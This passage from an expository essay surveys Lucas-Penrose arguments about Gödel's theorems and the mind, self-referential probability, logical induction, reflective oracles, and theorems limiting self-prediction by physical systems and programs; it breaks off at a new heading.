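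Chalmers found no obvious flaw in the argument, but he rejects the assumption that we know with certainty that we are sound. His derivation with McCullough shows that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. So the contradiction in step 6 need not come from the supposition "I am F".

Penrose answered that a reasoner can trust itself if it limits what it makes claims about. He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true sentence of the form "this program never halts" and nothing else. No computer could do this, but the reasoner is consistent. It can also be aware that all its assertions are true, as long as it never asserts that. The sentence "this reasoner does not assert this sentence" causes no trouble because it isn't about whether a program halts.

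The example shows that self-trust need not be contradictory, but it doesn't make the argument work, at least as Stern reconstructs it. Step 5 requires F to prove "if I am F, then G(F′)", a sentence about what human beings can prove. Stern points out that if the principles about human provability apply only to sentences of arithmetic, steps 3 and 5 no longer follow.

### Can anyone make the argument precise?

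Stern translates the argument into a formal language in which K(A) means that humans can in principle prove A. The translation relies on two principles: whatever humans can prove is true (factivity), and once we have derived a sentence, we may conclude that humans can prove it. With both principles, every step of the argument is valid.

John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that the two principles contradict each other in any theory with a little arithmetic. Such a theory contains a sentence D equivalent to "humans cannot prove D", much like the sentence G in Chalmers's derivation. Factivity lets us derive D, and the rule then implies that humans can prove D, which contradicts D.

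Contradictory premises imply every statement, including "I am F", so they give no special support to Penrose's conclusion. Stern notes that Chalmers and Shapiro had already identified this problem.

Epistemic arithmetic avoids such contradictions, but only because it has no formula for "the knower knows the sentence with number n". Penrose's argument needs such a formula, because "I am F" is a claim about all sentences at once. One could instead use a series of provability predicates, each applying only to sentences that contain earlier predicates. Stern, following Shapiro, says the problem then reappears at each level and the argument never reaches its conclusion.

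Penrose's reasoning also uses the notion of truth, so another approach is to add a truth predicate. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, finds that the argument needs "type-free" notions of truth and provability, which can apply to sentences that contain those same notions. He constructs a natural system of this kind, DTK, which proves Gödel's disjunction that either the mind surpasses every machine or some problems are absolutely undecidable. But Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK, and the system can neither prove nor refute either half of the disjunction. These results hold when Koellner strengthens the principles about provability, and he gives reasons to doubt that any plausible change to the theory of truth would help.

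Stern considers whether some other theory of truth might make the argument work. It would need at least the following principles:

- If A, then A is true. Step 3 uses this to get from "I am F" to the truth of that sentence.
- If A is true and "if A then C" is true, then C is true. Otherwise F′ might derive falsehoods from true axioms.
- For sentences of arithmetic, if A is true, then A. This leads from "G(F′) is true" to G(F′) itself.

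These principles are also contradictory. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not true". If L were not true, L would hold, and by the first principle it would be true. So L is true. Then L does not hold, so by the first principle "not-L" is also true. Since L and not-L are both true, the second principle implies that "0 = 1" is true, and the third implies that 0 = 1. Applying the principles only to sentences without the word "true" still leads to a contradiction, through the sentence D about human provability.

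Stern concludes that Penrose's argument cannot be carried out directly in any consistent theory. This result covers Stern's reconstruction of the argument and close variants of it, not every argument against mechanism. He finds a consistent theory of truth in which "I am F" is refutable for every F that uses ordinary logic. But in that theory some logical laws are not true, such as "L or not-L" for the sentence L above. Every system that uses ordinary logic therefore proves something untrue, so none can match a mind that proves only truths. Stern rejects this argument because it depends on an odd feature of the theory and has no intuitive support.

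### A limit for people and machines alike

Gödel's theorems do imply a limit on self-knowledge. If a reasoner is consistent and can do arithmetic, and some formal system captures everything the reasoner can prove, then the reasoner cannot prove that this system is consistent. This holds whether the reasoner is a person, a computer or the whole community of mathematicians. Lucas and Penrose need the further premise that human beings are exempt from this limit, and Gödel's theorems do not provide it.

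Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, reports that almost every logician who has written about Lucas's and Penrose's arguments has rejected them. Avron complains that people use the name "Lucas-Penrose thesis" for several different claims, including that the mind is more than the working of the brain and that no algorithm can produce all the theorems people can prove. He objects more generally that a purely mathematical theorem cannot settle a non-mathematical question without further assumptions.

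Avron makes the same criticism of Gödel's disjunction, and doubts that "everything human beings can prove" is a well-defined collection. Mathematicians have disagreed about which proofs are valid, for instance about whether a proof may treat an infinite collection as a completed whole. Koellner's proof of the disjunction doesn't remove this doubt, because DTK has axioms for how human provability behaves but doesn't show that anything in the world satisfies them.

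### The AI mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI systems solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list the disproof in May of an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, a September proof resolving the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and hundreds of other results in October. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

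These results do not refute Lucas. He allowed in 1961 that a machine might do better than human minds in nearly all respects, because his argument needs only, for each machine, one sentence that it cannot prove. He also allowed that a very complex artefact might come to have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer count as a machine. Gödel's theorems gave no reason to expect that computers could not solve such problems, since a program that lists all the consequences of a set of axioms will eventually print any statement that follows from them. The results also do not affect Penrose's claims about what ideal mathematicians could establish in principle.

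But Penrose also had expectations about actual computers. McDermott quotes a passage from *Shadows of the Mind* that describes human judgement, based on understanding, as "an essential thing that computers lack". Penrose supports this by arguing that if there are p choices at each step and a solution is n steps away, a computer may have to examine about pⁿ possibilities. With ten choices per step and fifty steps, that is 10⁵⁰, far too many for any computer. He therefore expected people to have the advantage in games where p is large but understanding can greatly reduce the choices worth considering.

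Mathematical research is similar, since there are far too many possible proofs to try them all. McDermott replied in 1995 that AI researchers routinely look for ways to reduce p, and that nothing in the formula prevents a program from having them. The 2026 results support McDermott. A blind search could not have produced them, so the systems must have had an effective way of finding promising steps, and they did this by computation. The results also count against Feferman's remark that machines cannot share the understanding involved in mathematical thought, if he meant that machines would lack the abilities that come with that understanding.

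De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs should be intelligible and give people insight, and that the new AI proofs have not met this standard. In the past, a mathematician usually had to grasp the key ideas behind a theorem to prove it. Other mathematicians could then learn those ideas, check the argument for themselves and use it in their own work. A formal proof, in which every inference is explicit, can pass a mechanical check even if nobody understands it.

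This is a reasonable complaint about the state of mathematics. Someone who knows only that a theorem has passed a computer check has learned a fact, but may have no idea why it is true or what else the method could prove. But the complaint is about what readers gain from a proof. It doesn't address how the system found the proof or whether the system understood anything.

Penrose could agree with De Toffoli and Duede and add that the AI systems don't understand their proofs either. But he also argued that understanding lets mathematicians establish things that no computation could, so a lack of understanding should limit what computers can prove. A computer that could prove everything mathematicians can, without understanding any of it, would be evidence against his view.

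## Does reasoning with probabilities remove the limits?

A reasoner that is certain of its own consistency ends up contradicting itself, but one that is merely very confident of it need not. Whether a reasoner with degrees of belief can ignore Gödel's results altogether depends partly on a related theorem about truth.

### Tarski's theorem

Arithmetic can express "provable in F", but Tarski showed in the 1930s that it cannot express "true". Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, state his theorem for any structure in which the axioms of PA hold. The language of arithmetic has no formula True(x) such that, for every sentence A, True(⌜A⌝) holds in that structure exactly when A does.

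Suppose there were such a formula, True. The diagonal construction would then give a "liar" sentence L equivalent to not-True(⌜L⌝). Since True(⌜L⌝) is by assumption equivalent to L, L would be equivalent to its own negation, which is a contradiction. The Gödel sentence has the same form, with Prov in place of True, but it leads to no contradiction because a sentence can be true without being provable.

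The theorem extends well beyond arithmetic. According to Weaver's *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), no consistent formal system with a minimum of expressive power can contain a truth predicate for its own sentences. Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language in a stronger language. Another response is to treat the liar sentence as neither true nor false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that a language that does this can't express which of its sentences are undefined.

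Probabilities can run into the same problem. Mercier and colleagues show that if a function P obeys the usual laws of probability, assigns 1 to every theorem of PA, and satisfies a natural rule called Gaifman's condition, then it assigns 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Under Gaifman's condition, the probability of "some number has property B" is the limit of the probabilities of "one of the numbers from 0 to n has property B" as n grows. No formula of arithmetic can define such a P, because it would also define arithmetical truth, which no formula of arithmetic can do.

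### A probability function that describes itself

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can contain a nearly exact description of its own probabilities. They add a symbol P to the language and look for a function P that assigns a probability to every sentence, including sentences that contain the symbol. The function has to obey the laws of probability, assign 1 to every theorem, and satisfy a reflection principle for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

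if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(⌜A⌝) < b") = 1.

If P(A) is 0.7, for example, then P assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜A⌝) is between 0.69 and 0.71", and to the same statement with any narrower margin around 0.7. The principle does not require P to assign probability 1 to "P(⌜A⌝) is exactly 0.7".

This small gap is what avoids the contradiction. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < ½".

- If P(G) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.45". That implies G, so P(G) would be 1.
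- If P(G) were 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) > 0.55". That implies not-G, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is ½, P assigns probability 1 only to statements that the value is within some margin of ½. These leave open whether it is below ½, so there is no contradiction.

The same reasoning rules out every value other than ½, so P(G) is exactly ½. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, ½ would be ruled out too, because P would have to assign probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) ≥ ½", which implies not-G. A reader of *Walkthrough of Definability of Truth*, an online explanation of the result, noticed that it stated the principle with ≤ in the first half and < in the second. Because a theorem A has probability 1, setting a and b to 1 in that version would give probability 1 to the contradiction "1 < P(⌜A⌝) < 1".

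To prove that a suitable function exists, Christiano and his co-authors consider, for any candidate P, the collection of all functions that obey the laws of probability, assign 1 to every theorem and describe P correctly in the sense of the principle. A function describes itself correctly if it belongs to its own collection, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a function exists.

The proof provides no algorithm, and Mercier and colleagues' results imply that no program can compute, to arbitrary precision, a function that obeys the laws of probability and assigns 1 to every theorem of PA.

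1. Go through the sentences of arithmetic in order, and add each sentence or its negation to a list.
2. Each time, choose an option that keeps the probability of the whole list above 0. At least one option does, and computing the probabilities more and more precisely eventually identifies one.
3. The list is consistent, since a contradiction has probability 0. It includes every theorem of PA, since the negation of a theorem also has probability 0.
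4. A program could therefore produce a complete and consistent extension of PA, which contradicts the first incompleteness theorem.

The self-describing function also assigns probability ½ to "P(⌜G⌝) < ½", but probability 0 to the value of P(⌜G⌝) being more than 1/n away from ½, for each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Both can hold only if the value might be below ½ by an infinitely small amount. That requires structures with elements beyond the ordinary numbers, like the ones in which Con(PA) can be false. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every function of this kind gives all of its probability to such structures. The self-describing function also violates Gaifman's condition, because it assigns probability at least ½ to "For some n, the value is more than 1/n away from ½" but probability 0 to every version that covers only finitely many n.

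Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* (2015) avoids the contradiction differently, by not giving every sentence a single probability. For some self-referential sentences, the theory only restricts the probability to the range from 0 to 1, inclusive.

### Logical induction

Ordinary probability theory has trouble with uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of the axioms and obeys the laws of probability must also be certain of the digit. Real reasoners haven't worked out all the consequences of what they know. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls this problem logical uncertainty and presents logical induction as one answer.

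*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computable process that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and revises them at each time step. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices.

- **Theorems:** A slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.
- **Prices:** Each sentence has a price between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in the sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
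- **Traders:** A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. Its computing time on day n can't grow faster than some fixed power of n, and its orders must change continuously with the prices.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem is published on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day without limit. A market is a logical inductor if no trader of this kind exploits it.

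A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once "A or B" is published, the shares are worth at least $10, even if PA never proves A or B individually. To prevent such profits, the prices must be consistent with logical relationships between sentences that nobody has proved or refuted.

To show that a logical inductor exists, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the permitted traders, give each a budget, and combine them into one large trader, with less weight for those further down the list. This large trader exploits the market if any individual trader does. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which exist because its orders change continuously with the prices. Its total gain over all days is at most $1, so no trader exploits the market.

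The prices of a logical inductor converge to limits that obey the laws of probability and assign 1 to every theorem. Mercier and colleagues' theorem implies that no program can compute these limits. A program can compute the prices on any given day, but those prices can violate the laws of probability.

### Confidence in consistency

If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor that receives the theorems of PA will set a price on day n for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" that approaches $1 as n increases. The same holds for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including theories stronger than PA.

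Con(PA) itself is different because PA neither proves nor refutes it. The inductor's probability for any such sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The theorems the inductor receives never rule out the structures in which Con(PA) is false. So it becomes confident that each finite search for a contradiction that an efficient program can describe will fail, but it never becomes certain that all of them will.

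Similarly, if a program runs forever but PA cannot prove it, the inductor's probability that the program runs forever does not approach 1. The inductor does learn to assign a probability near 0 to the program halting within any given computable number of steps.

### A sentence about its own price

An inductor can price sentences about its own prices, as well as sentences about the theory it learns from, such as the consistency of PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it learns to do this accurately. For example, an efficient program might write out a series of sentences A₁, A₂ and so on, and the inductor might price the claim "on day n, the price of Aₙ is between 60 and 70 cents". The claim's price that day is close to $1 if the price of Aₙ is inside this range by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it is outside by at least that margin. Both the margin and the error in the claim's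 price shrink towards 0 as n grows. This result is an approximate version of the reflection principle for a process that a computer can run.

Now let Xₙ be the sentence "the price of Xₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If its price is 40 cents, Xₙ is true, so a buyer gains 60 cents per share. If its price is 60 cents, Xₙ is false, so a seller gains 60 cents per share. A trader that bought at every price below 50 cents and sold at every other price would leave no stable price.

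The continuity requirement excludes such a trader. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually between those prices. At exactly 50 cents it doesn't trade, so the price can settle there. Other traders might stop buying at slightly different prices, but these differences can't last. If the price were below 49 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could gain at least 51 cents per share on each of those days. The price of Xₙ therefore approaches 50 cents as n increases.

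Each Xₙ is either true or false, depending on whether its price on day n is slightly below 50 cents. No efficient trader can reliably predict which. As n grows, the share of the first n sentences that are true repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one half. After day n, the inductor can eventually calculate what that day's price was, and the price of Xₙ then moves towards $0 or $1.

McCullough's subject with the brain probes could avoid error only by forming no belief about which light would flash. In Garrabrant and colleagues' version, a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think the claim "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%" is to be true. You can answer "about 80%" and remain unsure which side of 80% the scanner will show. You would know your own probability to within a small margin, but not precisely enough to tell whether the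 claim is true.

### Trusting later beliefs

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" only when it proves A. A logical inductor can trust its later beliefs more freely. The probability it gives a sentence today is close to the probability it expects to give on a given later day, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give A a probability above 95%, it gives A a probability of at least 95% now, even if it considers A unlikely without that assumption.

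There is a sensible exception. Let A be the sentence "my price for A on that later day will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, A is false, so the inductor should give A a probability near 0 conditional on such a price. Given only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it assigns A a probability of roughly 50%. The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "above 95%" with one that takes effect gradually around 95%.

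This trust is a weaker guarantee than a proof of soundness. It means that, apart from such paradoxical cases, the inductor can't efficiently predict how its later beliefs will be wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular later belief is correct.

### Which limits remain?

Reasoning with probabilities largely removes the contradictions that come from certainty. A reasoner can be highly confident that PA is consistent, know its own probabilities to within a small margin, and trust its later judgement without contradicting itself. The limits on what a program can compute remain, and they affect how useful the theorems about logical inductors are.

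These theorems describe what happens as n grows without end, but they don't specify how long to wait, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate this in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence A and any margin, a day after which the price of A stays within that margin of $1 if A is a theorem of PA. We could then decide whether A is a theorem by searching at the same time for a proof of A and for a day on which its price falls below a calculated bound. If A is not a theorem, its limiting price is below $1, so the second search eventually succeeds. But no program can decide in general what is provable in PA, so the supposed program cannot exist.

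A probability function can also fail to recognise its own good properties, even partially. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows this for functions like the one that Christiano and his co-authors proved to exist, which obey the laws of probability and satisfy the reflection principle. Such a function must assign probability 0 to the statement that it does both. The proof again uses a self-referential sentence. In this respect the function does worse than PA. If PA is consistent, it leaves Con(PA) open, but the function treats a true statement about itself as almost certainly false.

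Logical induction is also far too slow to use. The algorithm considers more and more possible traders, and tries one set of prices after another until it finds one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues describe its running time as "abysmal", and add that it cannot direct its computation to the questions that matter for a decision. They suggest that a version with a small set of simple traders might be practical in a limited domain, but they did not test this. Language models state degrees of confidence too, but they are not logical inductors, so only experiments can show how well that confidence matches their accuracy.

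## Can a system predict its own behaviour?

In McCullough's thought experiment, a subject with probes in the brain could not form a correct belief about which light would flash, because the lights reacted to that belief. Anyone who has to tell a machine what it will do can face the same problem if the machine reacts to the prediction. A system that predicts itself is especially exposed, since its prediction can influence what it does next. A forecast can also fail because it takes too long to compute, or because no forecasting method works for every program.

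### The contrarian

Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A box has a red lamp and a blue lamp, one of which will light at noon. At 11:59, a predictor must press a red or blue button to show which lamp it expects to light. A simple circuit detects which button was pressed and lights the other lamp. The predictor therefore gets the colour wrong, even though it knows every law of physics and every detail of the box, it has unlimited computing power, and the universe is deterministic.

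*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) expresses the problem as an equation. Let P be the prediction and A the act, each of them 0 or 1. A correct prediction requires P = A, but the box reads the prediction and does the opposite, so A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. The box doesn't need a mind or free will. It can be a computer programmed to output 1 when it reads 0 and 0 when it reads 1.

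What happens at noon is still determined. If the predictor presses red whenever it can't find a solution, the blue lamp will light, and everybody, including the predictor, can work this out in advance. The predictor just can't press the blue button to say so, because that would light the red lamp. So the contrarian prevents anyone from giving it a correct prediction, but not from knowing what it will do.

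The program D in the halting proof is a contrarian that does the opposite of what the halting checker outputs. Kleene's recursion theorem extends this to any predicting program that always gives an answer. A contrarian can obtain its own source code, run the predictor on it, and then do something else. Every such predictor is therefore wrong about at least one program, even if nobody tells that program the prediction.

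Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues (2026), in *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control*, explain how to build an optical experiment that makes its own forecast wrong. The experiment's controller runs a predictor on a description of the experiment to forecast which of two detectors will register a photon. It then adjusts the optics so that the photon goes to the other detector. The forecast fails because of the self-reference, so the same failure would occur in an ordinary computer without quantum equipment. The failure also requires the forecast to reach the adjustable optics during the same run. If engineers block that route, they can still use the description to set up later runs without causing the contradiction.

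### Wolpert's theorem

The physicist David Wolpert proved a result of this kind for physical devices in general, even ones more powerful than a Turing machine. *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part II* states the result as "No physical computer is predictable to itself." Its meaning depends on Wolpert's definitions of "computer" and "predictable".

Wolpert starts from the set of all possible histories of the universe. Choosing an input for a computer narrows this set to the histories in which the computer has that input. An output, which consists of a question about the universe and an answer, narrows the set in the same way. A system is predictable to a computer if the computer can be asked every yes-or-no question about the system's answer and, for each question, has some input that guarantees a correct reply.

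Wolpert emphasises in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems Part I* that this notion of prediction requires very little of the computer. The input need not describe the universe accurately. The computer may be wrong about which question it is answering, as long as the answer is right. It may even give the answer after the event. An impossibility proof for this weak notion also covers stricter ones that include the same questions.

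To prove this, suppose a computer C is predictable to itself. Then some input must guarantee that C correctly answers the question "Is C's answer 'no'?" If C answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so "yes" is wrong. If C answers "no", its answer is "no", so the correct answer was "yes". So no input can guarantee a correct answer.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because a computer counts as able to predict itself only if it can correctly answer *every* yes-or-no question about its own answer. A computer that fails on one paradoxical question could still correctly predict how warm its processor will be in an hour and which file it will open next.

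Wolpert also proves that two computers cannot both be predictable to each other, provided that every input to one can occur together with every input to the other. If they were, some input to the first computer would guarantee that its answer matches the second's, and some input to the second would guarantee that its answer is the opposite of the first's. If both computers got these inputs at the same time, their answers would have to be both equal and different, which is impossible. One-way prediction is still possible, so a large computer might predict a small one perfectly. But in any group of computers whose inputs are independent in this way, at most one can predict all the others.

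### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

Long before Wolpert, Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even a computer that obeys classical physics cannot fully predict its own future. Part of his case was that a predictor can't describe itself fast enough to keep up. In *Physical Unknowables*, Svozil recalls Popper's comparison with Tristram Shandy, the hero of an eighteenth-century novel, who writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it.

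Popper also used Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of the information it will have by then. Rummens and Cuypers reply that nothing forces the computer to consider this question. A better-designed predictor could respond to all mathematical questions with an error message and easily predict that it would. This reply seems right, because a question that is hard to answer doesn't make it hard to predict what a machine will print in response.

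The neuroscientist Donald MacKay applied the problem to people in 1960. Suppose your brain works like a clock, and a scientist observes it without disturbing it and calculates that you will choose tea. If you hear this prediction and believe it, your brain is no longer in the state the scientist used for the calculation. MacKay inferred that your choice is "logically indeterminate" until you make it, and he based a theory of free will on this.

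Rummens and Cuypers object that MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the person heard or believed it. This requirement is strange, because "The baby will sleep for another hour" may be true even if shouting it would wake the baby. Telling someone a prediction is an event like any other, so the future can depend on it.

Takács applies MacKay's reasoning to a man called Peter who computes his own decisions and reads the results on a screen. Reading each result adds information to his brain that the calculation did not include, so the calculation is out of date. Takács concludes that no physical agent can predict its own actions. However, the argument shows only that reading the result may change what Peter does. If he calculates that he will have coffee with breakfast and reads this, he will probably still have coffee, and the prediction will be correct.

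According to notes quoted in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* (Calude, Campbell and colleagues, 2008), Gödel thought that a complete theory of human behaviour should be possible. A "mischievous person" who learned the theory could act against it, so he concluded that no mischievous person would ever learn it. But he saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because "One does not deliberately do the opposite of what one wants."

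Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes a contrarian, the avoider, who can defy a prediction without being told what it is. The avoider has the same data as the predictor, knows the same laws and calculates just as well, so he can work out the prediction and do something else. Scriven concluded that the available information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

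The philosopher David Lewis and the biochemist Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), which sets out everything that Scriven's argument assumes about the avoider, including that the avoider "can do enough calculation". How much is enough depends on the opponent. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation. Given enough time, either could outdo a particular opponent, but it doesn't follow that both can have enough time in the same contest. A predictor that has worked out that the avoider will run out of time can predict what the avoider will do instead.

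Rummens and Cuypers think this objection fails if the predictor must commit itself at a fixed time and the predicted system then has time to react. That is true of the box with the lamps, which only has to detect a button. But Scriven's avoider isn't told the prediction and has to finish a calculation at least as long as the predictor's. So Lewis and Richardson's objection is a good reply to Scriven, but it doesn't affect a contrarian that is told the prediction.

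### Predicting from inside and from outside

Rummens and Cuypers argue that Scriven's conclusion also overlooks the difference between implying what the avoider will do and announcing it. Information about a deterministic universe can *imply* the avoider's action even if no one inside that universe can announce it without making the announcement false.

They explain the difference by counting equations. The laws of nature and the initial state of the universe determine both the prediction P and the act A. A predictor inside the universe also needs P = A, but P and A are already fixed, so nothing guarantees that this third condition holds. An observer outside the universe makes a separate prediction, P\*, which has no effect on anything inside. There are now three quantities and three equations, so P\* can always equal A. For the box with the lamps, the outside observer sees that the predictor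 will press red by default and that the blue lamp will then light.

Every predictor is part of the universe, but in practice it can often be treated as being outside the system it predicts because it barely affects that system. Astronomers can say where Jupiter will be next year because their calculations have no noticeable effect on its orbit.

Victor Gijsbers (2023), whose argument Takács reports and endorses, objects that even an observer outside the universe could not necessarily predict what happens inside it. If the observer follows an algorithm, a device inside the universe could run the same algorithm and do the opposite of what it predicts.

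Whether this works depends on whether the device has a deadline. Suppose it must act at noon, and it lights the red lamp if the algorithm hasn't produced a result by then. The observer's algorithm simulates everything that happens up to noon, including the device. To finish running this algorithm before noon, the device would have to simulate its own entire run in less time than the run takes. It can't, so it lights the red lamp. The observer can take as long as the simulation needs, and eventually gets the correct answer, "red". Without a deadline, the question might be whether the blue lamp will *ever* light. The device can then keep calculating indefinitely, and Gijsbers is right that an outside observer who follows an algorithm is no better off than one inside.

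### When the prediction changes the act

If a system reacts to a prediction P, its action is some function f of P, and a correct prediction has to satisfy P = f(P). Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of f. The contrarian's f has no fixed point. At the other extreme, a machine that reads each prediction and always carries it out has f(P) = P, so every prediction comes true.

When the outcome can vary gradually, solvable cases are less exceptional than Rummens and Cuypers think. In 1954, Herbert Simon showed this for published election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani did so for published forecasts of events such as price changes.

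Suppose a candidate would win 65% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. Some voters like to support the underdog, so publishing a forecast of p per cent changes her share to 78 − 0.3p per cent.

- If the pollsters publish 65%, she gets 58.5%.
- If they publish 50%, she gets 63%.
- If they publish 60%, she gets 60%.

The 65% forecast would have been right if the pollsters had not published it, but the only correct forecast they can publish is 60%.

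Such a forecast exists whenever the result changes continuously with the published figure. If the pollsters published 0%, the result could not be lower, and if they published 100%, it could not be higher. Since the result changes without jumps as the published figure rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point. A more general theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

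If the candidate's vote share jumps as the published forecast changes, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if the candidate gets 60% after any forecast below 50%, and 40% after any other forecast, no published figure is correct. The box with the lamps is an extreme case because it has only two possible outcomes.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the pollsters have to find it, which requires knowing how voters will react. There may also be several correct forecasts. If voters prefer to back the likely winner, a forecast of 40% and a forecast of 60% might both come true, and the pollsters' choice between them would decide the election.

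### Reflective oracles

A forecast can also be a probability. Suppose the box reads a number p, the forecast probability of blue, and lights the blue lamp with probability 1 − p. Then the forecast p = ½ is correct. But another box could always light blue when p is ½ or less, and red otherwise. No forecast is correct for this box, because the actual probability of blue jumps from 1 to 0 as p passes ½, and so never equals p.

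In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to smooth out such jumps. They imagined a device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?" The programs can flip coins and consult the oracle, even about themselves. For a program that always halts, the oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

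Let M be a program that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

- If the oracle always said yes, M would always output 0, and yes would be wrong.
- If it said yes 30% of the time, M would output 1 with probability 70%, so the oracle should always have said yes.
- If it says yes half the time, M outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

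The stubborn box could read the exact forecast and react to it, whereas M gets only a single random answer, so M's behaviour changes gradually as the oracle's odds change. Fallenstein and her co-authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that one oracle can answer questions about all such programs at once. They used these oracles to model players in a game who all have to predict one another's actions.

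The oracle gives the correct probabilities for M's outputs, but not what M will output on a particular run. No ordinary program can replace the oracle. If one could, M could use the program's code to estimate its probability of answering yes, instead of relying on one random answer. M would then output 0 if yes was the likelier answer and 1 if it wasn't, so the program would be wrong about M.

### Forecasts that arrive too late

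A prediction that has no effect on the act can still come too late to be useful. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine a cook who chooses each morning from thousands of possible breakfasts. Scientists scan his apartment in the evening, start an exact simulation of it, and lock the computer in a safe. The cook can't react to a forecast he never sees, so the simulation will correctly show what he has for breakfast, but it may not finish until he has eaten.

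*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) proves that some delay is unavoidable for any completely general prediction method. The proof concerns programs that must answer yes or no within T steps, where T depends on the length of the program and its input, and failing to answer counts as no.

1. Suppose that a method F correctly predicts the answer of every such program on every input, and that F also takes at most T steps.
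2. Write a program G that takes the code of any program k, uses F to predict what k answers when its input is its own code, and gives the opposite answer.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so G is also one of the programs that F has to predict.
4. When G gets its own code as input, it answers the opposite of what F predicts. So F is wrong about G, which contradicts the first step.

A method that is always right must therefore sometimes take longer than the program it predicts. Such a method does exist, since one can run each program for T steps and see what it answers.

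Calude and colleagues reach a similar result without a contrarian. They show that no universal computer can reproduce the output of every computation, including its own, in less time than the computation took. For any output the computer can produce, at least one program is the fastest at producing it, so the computer can't reproduce that program's output in less time.

Lloyd draws a stronger conclusion, that anyone who wants to predict our decisions needs on average at least as much computation as we do. The proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that every general method is slow in *some* cases. Lloyd also gives a good counterexample. For years he studied the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe, felt that anything was possible, and then ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

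Many other processes have shortcuts. Krumm and Müller give the example of Kepler's laws, which predict the orbit of a gas planet without tracking its molecules. If a program adds 3 to a counter at every step, we can tell without running it that the counter will rise by 3,000,000 in a million steps. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that every individual result has a trivial shortcut, a program that just prints it. But someone who doesn't know the result yet can't tell which program that is.

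The physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that the only way to find out what most complex processes will do is to go through all their steps, a property he called computational irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye define it exactly and prove that nothing can compute the later states of an irreducible process faster than a simulation of the process. Irreducibility must be shown separately for each particular system, and neither their proof nor Lloyd's shows it for human beings.

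An outsider can also find out what a system will do before it does it by running a copy on faster hardware. The system can't do this on its own hardware, because the forecasting takes up some of its computing time. To predict its own behaviour in advance, it needs a shortcut or a second computer.

### No method for every program

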